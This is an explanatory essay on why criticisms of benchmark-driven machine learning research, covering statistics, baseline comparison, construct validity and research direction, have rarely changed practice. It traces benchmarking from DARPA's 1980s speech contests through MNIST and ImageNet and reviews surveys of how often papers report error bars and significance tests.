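# Why critiques of benchmark-driven machine learning research rarely change practice

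## What is benchmark-driven research, and how did it become the norm?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. To make software that reads handwriting, for example, a researcher collects thousands of images of letters, each labeled with the right answer, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Researchers judge most new methods by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a task with a fixed dataset and a metric, which is a rule that turns a program's answers into a number, such as the percentage of images it labels correctly. Many researchers use the same benchmark to compare their methods.

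Benchmark-driven research treats a better benchmark score as the main evidence of progress. Researchers pick a benchmark, alter an existing method until its score rises, and publish the result. Critics, many of whom work on benchmarks themselves, have complained about this for decades, yet most of the habits they attack persist. This is more puzzling because benchmarking began as a reform. After a critic attacked how speech researchers supported their claims, the field lost funding, and a government agency later restored it on the condition that everyone evaluate their systems on the same test.

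### One paper, from dataset to verdict

In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a paper on reading documents with neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths change during training. The paper introduced MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits that researchers were still using two decades later, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. The common version has 60,000 images for training and a held-out test set of 10,000, which researchers use only to score the finished method. Without this separation, a program that had only memorised its training images would get a perfect score and still fail on new digits.

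The metric for MNIST is test error, the percentage of the 10,000 test images that a method gets wrong. For several years LeCun's personal website hosted an informal leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by benchmark score. Some of its entries date from February 1999.

| Method | Test error (%) | Wrong answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (adds up weighted pixel values) | 12.0 | 1,200 |
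| Nearest neighbours (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0 | 500 |
| Support vector machine, degree-4 polynomial | 1.1 | 110 |
| LeNet-5 neural network, with distorted training images | 0.8 | 80 |
| Boosted LeNet-4 neural network, with distorted training images | **0.7** | 70 |

A typical machine learning paper has a table like this one. The upper rows are baselines, existing methods that the authors compare with their own. The bottom row is the authors' method, and its score is in bold because it is the state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported so far on the benchmark. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of artificial intelligence research on which much of this section draws, describe bold type as the usual way for authors to signal a record.

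The paper then goes to a conference, since the big annual conferences in machine learning have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. A few reviewers read it and recommend acceptance or rejection. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, a state-of-the-art result became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major venues.

Look again at the last two rows. The gap between them is ten images. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting strengths of the connections and the order in which the images arrive. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so a second run with a different seed will usually give a slightly different score. The selection of test images adds noise of its own. For an error rate p measured on n independent images, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.008 and n = 10,000 that comes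 to about 0.09 percentage points, which is nearly the whole gap between first and second place. (Both methods faced the same images, so a comparison image by image could be sharper than this rough figure. The leaderboard gave readers no way to make one.)

None of this was unique to MNIST. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) observe that leaderboards should make clear which differences are significant, but rarely report error bars, which show how much a score could vary by chance.

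### Artificial intelligence without a shared measure

People usually trace the field of artificial intelligence to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. For its first three decades, the field had very little that resembled the table above. Koch and Peterson describe schools centered on a few strong personalities. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what became Carnegie Mellon University, wanted programs that imitated human problem-solving. John McCarthy wanted programs that reasoned in formal logic, and Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell built networks modeled on the brain. They did not agree on what "intelligence" meant, so a success for one school never counted against another.

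The schools mostly demonstrated their methods on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a simulated robot moving simulated blocks. Researchers assumed a method that worked on a toy problem would also work on a real one. It rarely did, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Before benchmarks, funders had no reliable way to tell good work from bad. The main one was the US Defense Department's research agency, first called ARPA and later DARPA. Early on, it funded people and let them choose their projects. In 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million, much of it for Marvin Minsky's work. According to a history commissioned by DARPA and quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work they funded. They went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented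 to each other.

Peer review was not much of a safeguard either. Church and Hestness recall that in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, reviewers gave high grades to papers from their own school and low grades to the rest. Researchers also habitually declared a problem solved at the end of each grant and promised something harder in the next. When Church was preparing a paper in 1988 on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), colleagues said that tagging was solved, as was everything else in syntax. It wasn't, and the audience welcomed a modest program that worked. Church was on the winning side of the later change, and this account may flatter that side a little, but it fits what the DARPA history found about the same years.

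Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, was an exception. Its researchers had been running shared tasks since the 1960s. They took a library of documents, a set of test queries and a list of which documents were relevant to which query, and scored every system against the list. Church and Hestness write that reviewers in the field trusted good numbers whichever school they came from, but add that the field was tiny and that almost everyone in it had studied under one of two people or their students. By 1985, the rest of artificial intelligence had had about twenty years to copy the shared test and had not done so.

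Researchers did point out the problem. McCarthy used his 1984 presidential address to the field's main American association to plead for more rigorous evaluation, and Paul Cohen and Adele Howe published a manifesto on how to do it in 1988. By then investors had lost faith in expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies had been selling as substitutes for human specialists, and start-ups and easy grants were disappearing. Koch and Peterson judge that the manifesto came too late. But McCarthy's earlier address did not change how the field's members worked either, even though he was as eminent an insider as the field had.

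### The critic who cost the field its money

The criticism that did change practice came from John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, who had supervised the invention of the transistor. In 1966 he wrote a polite but discouraging report on machine translation for the US National Academies. In 1969 he wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea" or curing cancer. He objected to the field's methods, arguing that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and gained no "simple, clear, sure knowledge".

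Koch and Peterson write that Pierce's criticism largely eliminated interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last programme in the early 1970s. The criticism mostly reduced the amount of research in those years and did not improve its quality.

The reform came when DARPA wanted to return to speech recognition without a repeat of what had happened before. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA would choose the problem and break it down into a task that researchers could attempt and measure. Each team would build a system, and all the systems would transcribe the same previously unseen recordings. The team whose system got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods so that others could learn from them. Koch and Peterson explain this rule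 with Pierce's phrase about simple, clear, sure knowledge.

The arrangement became known as the common task method, or common task framework, though people who disliked it called the contests "bake-offs". Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines it by a formal quantitative metric, shared training data and an open competition. The early DARPA programme also had a neutral scorer, the government standards body now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that no team marked its own work.

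Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Accounts differ over how to share the credit, and *Datasets* credits Wayne with the idea and does not mention Sears. Two systems competed. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, with knowledge about speech written in by hand. The engineering firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The model learns these probabilities from recordings. Such models had existed since the 1960s, and theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won by a small margin.

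The result was shaky by later standards. BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers, using a system fitted to each speaker's voice, and about a month later Carnegie Mellon reported on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The following year Wayne invited five more teams, and this time the statistical approach won decisively. In its final report on its system, BYBLOS, BBN described the accuracy as the highest to date on the government's standard test of continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Like modern state-of-the-art claims, this one cited a record on a named test.

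Everyone knew the metric was crude, since it counted correct words and ignored whether the wrong ones were trivial or ruined the sentence. Koch and Peterson argue that it still settled, in two years, a dispute between rules and statistics that argument had failed to settle. Speech researchers did not enjoy the process. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, recalled a colleague saying it was "like being in first grade again". The researchers went along with it at a time when money was scarce and this work was funded.

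Speech researchers changed how they worked only when a funder made grants depend on it, and this is the fact about benchmarking most relevant to its later critics. Shared tests existed in the 1960s, and senior people asked for rigour in the 1980s, but neither was enough. Pierce's letter had an effect because funders read and believed it, and even then it took about sixteen years and a willing programme manager to turn the complaint into a rule.

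Funding was only part of the reason benchmarks became the norm. According to a summary in Interactive AI Magazine of an article by Liberman and Wayne, who are hardly neutral, the DARPA programmes succeeded because of clear numerical targets, steady multiyear funding and the common task method. The summary also mentions the larger datasets and faster computers that arrived over the same period. Once the tests existed, researchers came to want them. Church recalls, in a passage quoted in *Datasets*, that people who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". With a score within the hour, a researcher could see whether that morning's change had helped. Grants drew researchers into the contests, and they stayed because the scores were useful. Some groups joined without any funding.

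### What spread, and what got left behind

The first widely distributed speech dataset was TIMIT, which DARPA funded and which was released on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contained about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets.

Elsewhere, benchmarking spread without orders from funders. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets on a server that anyone could download from. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, remembered that researchers took to the collection quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. This is the best counterexample to the view that funding alone made benchmarking the norm. It was also an easier change to adopt, since downloading a dataset saves researchers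 work, while taking part in a government evaluation adds to it.

Church and Hestness write that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. They date the change in machine learning itself somewhat later, recalling that the field's leading conference, now called NeurIPS, was mostly theoretical not many years before they wrote. Computer vision had the MNIST benchmark, and companies began to sponsor contests. From 2006 to 2009, the film-rental company Netflix ran a public competition to predict its customers' ratings, with a $1 million prize, and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams.

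Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner. This was close to the DARPA design, which kept the test data from contestants and had someone else do the scoring. Most benchmarking outside competitions dropped both precautions. Anyone could download the MNIST test images and labels, run a method on them as often as they liked, and report the best result. Shared datasets and metrics spread through the field because they were convenient, while hidden test data and independent scoring took money and time and mostly stayed with organised competitions. Much of what critics now object to comes from the absence of these two precautions.

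The 2012 ImageNet competition made benchmarks central to the whole field. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries sorted into categories. The yearly contest used 1,000 of these categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's.

Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger. Its makers trained it on graphics cards, chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic neural networks use, and so could go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Researchers concluded that bigger networks and more data would bring better scores, and for a decade they were right. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks but still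 calls ImageNet inseparable from the revolution that followed.

### Koch and Peterson's explanation

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a science can decide what counts as progress. In "organic" evaluation, reviewers, readers and citing authors weigh a claim over years on several qualities at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much it explains. In "formal" evaluation, as in a drug trial, a central body picks one quality, or very few, and sets a standard procedure for measuring it. Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation where someone outside the science needs a clear answer. Koch and Peterson argue that artificial intelligence is unusual because formal evaluation largely took over the field, including research aimed at understanding.

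*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of the paper, explains the rise of benchmarking mainly by its symbiosis with deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks). Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks with enough data and computing power were more accurate than any other method. The networks are also opaque, so reviewers cannot judge whether their reasoning is sound or their theory elegant. As the networks spread, reviewers had less to assess by slower kinds of judgement and were left with the score. The earlier, 2024 version has the same elements but gives more of the credit to graphics cards, large datasets and technology companies' money.

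Koch and Peterson support this with 45 long interviews, archives that include the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, the father of expert systems, and a count of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. The interviews are good evidence for how the DARPA contests came about, since they include the programme managers who introduced formal evaluation and a lead scientist on BBN's winning system. They are weaker evidence about the researchers whose methods lost out, because many leading figures of the earlier era had died and the interviewers had to rely on former students and documents. The paper count shows that work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat. It cannot show how much of this difference was due to benchmarking and how much to the fact that the networks worked better, in products as well as on tests.

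Benchmarks had been important for about 25 years before 2012 without narrowing the field to one approach. Through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods competed, each with its own advantages, and accuracy was the first consideration among several. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data. Plain tables of accuracy have since largely replaced these graphs. The long delay suggests that benchmarking alone did not cause the narrowing, which also required a way to turn money and computing power into higher scores fairly reliably.

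That also changed who could decide how research was measured. In 1985 one official with a small budget could do so for a whole line of research, because there was hardly any other money. In 2022, by Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. "NIST no longer matters", Church told them. The largest spenders now choose which scores to announce, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks they highlight serve market positioning more than measurement.

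## What have critics objected to, and what would each remedy cost?

The critics of the 1980s wanted machine learning researchers to run more experiments. Langley made that case in a 1988 editorial, and researchers took it up. Chris Drummond revisited the editorial in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006). Large experimental sections were routine by then, but Drummond thought the field had ignored most of Langley's advice. *Position* (2024), a call to rethink empirical research in machine learning, lists more than fifteen works that gave such warnings, starting with Langley's.

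Critics have raised four kinds of objections, about statistics, comparison, validity and direction, and all four apply to the MNIST table. The ten-image gap between its two best networks may be luck. LeCun's group may have put more effort into its own networks than into the rival methods. The goal of the research was to read documents, and a program that names single digits may still be unable to do that. Even a correct ranking does not explain why one network beat the other.

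### Statistics

Suppose an existing model answers 80% of a test's items correctly and a new one answers 81%. The new model's authors would print the 81 in bold. If each model faced its own random sample of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical amount by which the luck of the sample shifts the gap, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. The one-point gap is little more than half of that. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only 5% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a one-point gap reaches the threshold at about 12,000 items. Even then a model that really is one point better would pass only about half the time, since the measured gap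 falls below the true one as often as above it.

Most benchmarks test both models on the same items, which makes a difference between them much easier to detect. Only items that exactly one model gets right can separate them. If a 1,000-item test has 100 of these, a one-point lead means that the new model wins 55 and loses 45. The standard error falls to √(0.10 / 1,000), or about 1.0 point, and the lead would reach significance with about 3,800 items. With 1,000 items it is still weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split of 55 to 45 or more lopsided over a third of the time.

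Williams (2026) emphasizes this kind of paired test in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*. It takes almost no extra work, because researchers only have to keep each model's answers item by item instead of the totals. Williams still thinks researchers often compare models poorly.

The calculation covers luck in the choice of test items but not luck in training, which authors can measure only by training the model again with other random seeds. Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi (2012), in *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches*, objected to reporting one result per problem for methods that depend on a random start, and asked for at least a small sample of runs. Training with five seeds costs five times as much as training once. That may mean an afternoon of computing for a small model, but almost no one outside a few companies can afford it for the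 largest models. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, compared estimates of training costs with the research budgets of American universities. By these estimates, training one large model cost about as much as a university in the top 15% spent on all its research in a year, and roughly a hundred times what the median university spent. They also counted the results in the 50 most cited computational linguistics papers of each year. Three quarters of the recent papers had between 100 and 300 numbers in their tables, so repeating everything is a lot to ask even when each run is cheap.

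Critics who agree on the problem still propose different remedies. In *Warning* (2010), Drummond and Japkowicz could not settle on one position, so they presented two, "Revision" and "Reform". Revision would teach researchers as much statistics as psychologists and economists learn, so that they could choose the right significance test for each case. Reform would drop most tests, because readers routinely mistake the result for the probability that a claim is true, and because the calculation assumes that the data are a random sample. The popular benchmark datasets of the time were not random samples. One of them, a set of DNA sequences, had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while in real DNA the ratio is closer to 1 to 20.

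Reform has a point here, since a narrow error bar around a score on unrepresentative data gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. But the check is still worth doing, because a lead that could easily be luck on the benchmark itself is no better as evidence about performance elsewhere. To avoid the misreading, Williams recommends Bayesian methods, which estimate the probability that one model beats the other, given some starting assumptions. However, an author who followed the 2010 debate closely could have come away unsure whether to run more tests or fewer.

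The larger drawback is a weaker headline claim. In the example above, an author who reports the gap honestly has to replace "new state of the art" with "no clear difference".

### Comparison

A performance gap between two methods can be far too large to be due to chance and still mislead, if researchers worked harder on their own method than on the baselines. John Hooker, a Carnegie Mellon professor, described this problem in *Testing Heuristics* (1995) for a neighbouring field, the design of search programs for hard problems in logic and planning. Researchers adjust their own programs' settings to suit the test problems, and Hooker asked whether they should also adjust their competitors' settings, and how much adjustment would be fair. He saw no answer. Unequal effort can also put new methods at a disadvantage. Established commercial programs had decades of engineering behind them, and Hooker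 relayed a suggestion that one important family of methods might have looked too unpromising to pursue had it appeared a few years later.

Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, carried the point into machine learning. Researchers may find that their favourite method is best merely because they know how to get the most out of it. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, also measured how much of the available improvement an old, simple method already delivers. Linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the earliest formal method for sorting things into classes, draws a straight boundary between them. For ten randomly selected datasets, Hand took the error rate from always guessing the commonest class (m₀), the error rate of the linear method (m_L) and the lowest error rate in the published literature (m_T). The linear method's share of the possible gain is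 then

(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

On the Segmentation dataset, the three rates were 76.0%, 8.3% and 1.4%, which makes the share 91%. The lowest share among the ten datasets was 85%. Hand concluded that later methods offered only small further gains, which might vanish in use, where new cases differ from the training data and the labels are uncertain.

Willi Sauerbrei, a colleague, told Hand that the same figures could be read differently. On Segmentation, the linear method made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one, which would matter to a user harmed by each mistake. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand also agreed with one of the paper's critics that recent years had brought substantial advances. AlexNet's lead on ImageNet six years later was clearly real. Hand's warning has held up better for data that come as rows of measurements. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021)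 cites a comparison on clinical records in which logistic regression, another simple linear method, did as well as deep neural networks.

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that re-examined results in various parts of machine learning and found weak baselines nearly everywhere. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 beat all the neural methods up to 2019. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old technique outperformed all the newer methods. When researchers gave competing methods for measuring similarity the same underlying network and tuning budget, the best ones differed only marginally. Scoring can also skew comparisons. In machine translation, unreported choices about how to compute BLEU, the standard metric, can change a score by as much as 1.8 points, while on one dataset the gap between first and second place was 0.14.

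Leaked test data also inflates scores. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set, and models lost up to 14% of their score when researchers removed them. Researchers also reuse the same test sets for years and copy whatever scored well, so their methods might gradually fit the tests' quirks, but this has mostly not happened. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in theory, someone who deliberately exploits the scores of earlier models can raise the score of the i-th model by an amount of order √(i/N), where N is the number of test items. With 100 models and 10,000 items, that is on the order of ten points. In practice, Liao and colleagues report little or no such overfitting after as much as a decade of reuse on MNIST, ImageNet and more than 100 public prediction contests on Kaggle.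 This makes reuse one of the critics' weaker objections, although most of the evidence comes from tasks that ask for a category, and benchmarks that ask for a number may be more fragile.

The remedy is to tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, remove duplicates, and show which parts of the new method matter. Researchers do the last with an ablation study, in which they remove one component at a time and measure the score again. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) explain why this matters, citing a finding by Gábor Melis and colleagues. A series of papers had credited their gains to new network designs, but when Melis's group tuned all the networks equally, the LSTM, a network for sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best.

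Lipton and Steinhardt estimate that meeting their standards would, in many cases, take a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. That is fair for small models, but they concede an exception. The AlexNet paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, yet the result was so important and the runs needed so much computation that waiting for a cleaner paper might not have been worthwhile.

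Tuning the baseline is the remedy most likely to undo a paper's claimed improvement. Adding error bars may reduce a win to a tie, but a well-tuned baseline can outperform the new method, and the more carefully the author tunes it, the more likely that becomes. Readers usually can't see this effort, because the results table gives the baseline's score but not the hours spent tuning it.

### Validity

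Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of people, where nobody can observe intelligence directly and a score is evidence of it only if further assumptions hold.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was the most widely used language benchmark when Raji, Bender and colleagues wrote *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). GLUE's makers collected about 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded those with licensing trouble, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They did not base the selection on any theory of what understanding language involves. Dehghani and colleagues count seven of the eight tasks as matching exercises, in which a model judges how two pieces of text relate. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft announced that one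 of its models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, the harder successor, and called this a milestone toward general AI.

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's ranking depends on its choice of tasks. They averaged the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks over every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 disagreed about the top three. An equally sensible choice of tasks could have put a different model first.

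The complaint is older than language benchmarks. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) reviewed the papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading meetings. Of 148 papers with experiments, 34 used only synthetic data and the University of California collection that Aha had started, and one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Researchers had spent years building better classifiers of irises and mushrooms without any visible effect on botany. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%, so an average of the two accuracies is meaningless for either purpose.

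In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give the most exact version of what critics now ask for. They write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. By ordinary statistics, the scores show how the models will do on more data of the same kind if the test data are independent of the models, come from a single stable source and are numerous enough. To conclude from ImageNet that the field is getting better at recognising images in general, a researcher must also show that gains there carry over to other collections and that ImageNet's categories are a reasonable stand-in for the task. (By one analysis that Raji and colleagues cite, 45% of its images came from the United States and 1% from China.) Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state the conclusion they want, list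 its assumptions, gather evidence for and against each one, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Authors can write "our model leads on these eight tasks" as quickly as "our model understands language better", but the larger claim is often what made the work sound important. Supporting it takes far more resources, mostly people's time. Raji and colleagues suggest sets of test items that systematically cover a skill, analysis of a system's errors, and separate scores for different groups of people. Wagstaff wanted authors to measure results in money saved or lives preserved, and gave an example that few doctoral students could match in every paper. It was a project on detecting oxygen shortage in unborn babies, whose makers worked with clinicians, showed that their system could catch half of the cases early enough to act, and then moved on to clinical trials.

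Validity also has no threshold like the 1.96 used for statistical significance. Raji and colleagues quote the benchmark researchers Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who know of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid. A reviewer can notice that a claim is wider than the evidence, but judging whether the evidence would support a somewhat narrower claim may take an expert in language, medicine or mushrooms.

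### Direction

Fixing all of this would not answer Hooker's main objection, made in 1995, which was to competitive testing itself. Hooker wrote that such testing shows which algorithm is faster "but not why", because each algorithm includes every clever device its author can think of and nobody can tell which one made it faster. Hooker compared this to learning structural engineering by building whole bridges and seeing which is strongest.

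Hooker gave an example of the alternative, a controlled experiment. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every formula in a list true. Programs solve it by picking a variable, trying true, then trying false, and repeating this on what remains. A "branching rule" determines which variable to pick. Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some rules work better than others. The first was that good rules steer toward branches that probably contain a solution, and experiments refuted its predictions about which rules would win. The second was that good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible, and the experiments agreed with its predictions. To isolate the effect of the rules, they put every rule into the same plain program, which was slower than the best in the literature. Hooker observed that,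 by conventional norms, such a study "makes no contribution".

Hooker also thought that competition between algorithms shapes the tests they compete on. Test problems tend to enter a collection because somebody published an algorithm that did well on them, and later algorithms survive if they do well on the collection, so methods with different strengths look like failures. Dehghani and colleagues made the same argument about GLUE 26 years later. Matching tasks, which involve comparing two texts, suit the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because it can compare the texts word by word. They suspect that equally practical tasks would have encouraged other designs. Drummond and Japkowicz say that early researchers cared whether a person could understand the rules a program had learned, but that interest faded partly because nobody could measure how understandable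 the rules were.

The current version of the critique is *Position* (2026), by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, a mathematician at York University in Toronto. It argues that researchers should start from an idea about how learning systems work, derive a "signature" that the idea predicts, and design an experiment to look for it. Mixup, for instance, trains a network on blends of two examples. If the idea behind it is right, the network's output should change in roughly a straight line as the blend shifts from one example to the other. A researcher can check that on a modest computer, whether or not the method sets a record. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis go further and want their field to dismantle benchmarking, on environmental, social and scientific grounds.

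The critics have received some decent replies. In Drummond and Japkowicz, the Revision side warns that if papers presented all ideas as equally useful, researchers would waste time coding up dead ends. Readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft compared research to the standard way of training neural networks, which takes many rough steps and usually arrives sooner than a method that computes each step exactly. Lipton and Steinhardt answered that several of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful investigations of why training worked. Hooker's position is more moderate than the 1995 title, *We Have It All Wrong*, suggests. It keeps benchmarks for finished products and asks for controlled experiments in research, but a machine learning paper often has to serve as both product and research.

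Hooker, who pictured a lone experimenter trying out ideas at night on a workstation, proposed the remedy that needs the least computing. But this remedy requires authors to write a paper without a headline result, whereas the others only put that result at risk.

### What each remedy costs the author

In *Classifier Evaluation* (2008), Japkowicz asked why criticism of the field's standard testing method had achieved so little. Perhaps critics had written in isolation from one another, or perhaps their criticisms were inconvenient. Isolation is now a weaker explanation, since Liao and colleagues gathered the evidence in one place in 2021 and Williams was still complaining in 2026. However, counts of published papers are a better guide to practice than critics' impressions.

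The remedies are inconvenient in very different ways and sometimes conflict. For example, Lipton and Steinhardt want ablations to be normal, while Diaz-Rodriguez counts exhaustive ablations among the demands that favour rich laboratories. Reviewers also can't always see whether an author has followed a remedy. When they can't, a careful author does the extra work but looks no more careful than a rival who skipped it. The estimates below of what each remedy requires are rough, and assume a model that its authors can afford to train more than once.

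| Critique | Remedy | Cost to the author | Can a reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Compare models item by item and report the uncertainty | Hours; a small lead may become a tie | Yes |
| Statistics | Train with several random seeds | Training bill multiplied by the number of seeds; same risk to the lead | Mostly, though authors could leave out bad runs |
| Comparison | Tune baselines equally, remove leaked data, run ablations | Days to weeks; the improvement may vanish | Partly: the choice of baselines shows, the effort spent on them does not |
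| Validity | Claim only what the test measures | A few sentences; a less impressive claim | Yes |
| Validity | Gather evidence for the wider claim | Months, and often outside experts | Only with knowledge of the subject |
| Direction | Test an explanation instead of seeking a record | Little computing; no record to report | Yes, but judging its worth takes more thought than reading a ranking |

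## What do counts of published papers show about whether practice changed?

Critics often judge a field by the papers that annoyed them, which are a poor sample. A better method is to take every paper of some kind from a conference, record which habits its authors followed, and repeat this for other years. Such counts show that some habits critics asked for spread through most of a field in about five years, while others became rarer. If critiques rarely changed practice, the share of papers with each habit should have stayed roughly flat.

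### Error bars and significance tests

The oldest of these counts, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), covers the 174 papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003 that compared at least two methods by some performance score. The share that reported deviations or confidence intervals was 32% in 1999, 42% in 2000, 48% in 2001, 42% in 2002 and 19% in 2003. Some years had few relevant papers (in 1999 there were 19, so one paper shifts the share by about five points), and the swings may not mean much. The share over all five years was about 35%.

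Fourteen years later, NeurIPS papers looked much the same. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed the conference's 2017 papers and kept 121 that proposed new methods for learning from labeled examples in tables. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Confidence intervals appeared in 39 papers (32%), none of which explained how the intervals were calculated.

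Formal comparisons, such as a significance test between the new method and a rival, seem to have become much rarer. Király and colleagues found them in four papers, about 3%. Demšar had found some overall comparison in 26 to 53% of papers, depending on the year, but that included papers that simply tallied the datasets on which each method won. To exclude these, Király and colleagues counted only t-tests, a common kind of significance test, and put the earlier share at 4 to 16%. But that range covers only t-tests between two methods, and Demšar also counted t-tests of one method against several others and of every method against every other. Including these raises the yearly share to between 15 and 37%, assuming that no paper used more than one kind. So the drop was probably steeper than Király and colleagues estimated.

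However, most of the tests that disappeared were t-tests. Demšar thought these unsuitable for comparing methods across datasets, because papers usually have too few datasets and scores on different datasets are not on a common scale. He recommended rank-based tests instead. Authors at these conferences seem to have given up t-tests without adopting rank-based ones.

The counts depend heavily on the method. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched all 194 papers from the 2017 ICLR, another leading conference, for the phrase "confidence interval". They found it in 11, or 6%, compared with the 32% that human readers found at NeurIPS the same year. Part of the gap must come from the search itself, since an author who prints "81.2 ± 0.3" in a table has reported an error bar without writing the phrase. Bajgar and colleagues call their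 search rough. They also read the papers on one popular reading-comprehension benchmark, the Children's Book Test, where the result is harder to attribute to the method. None of the more than ten papers used a statistical test or a confidence interval, and most gave the score of the best single model without saying how many models had been trained.

The survey with the worst results deserves the least weight. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, the main computer vision conference. They were the five most cited and five chosen at random from the 200 most cited. None reported uncertainty or a significance test, though seven had public code. But with a sample of ten, the true share of papers reporting either could still be about a quarter. One person also did all the reading, and such highly cited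 papers are hardly typical.

The best evidence of improvement comes from graph learning, which applies machine learning to networks, such as atoms joined by bonds or articles joined by citations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and counted a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results had one. The share of papers reporting them rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Ritzert used the same procedure for every year, so the rise can't come from two teams using different definitions.

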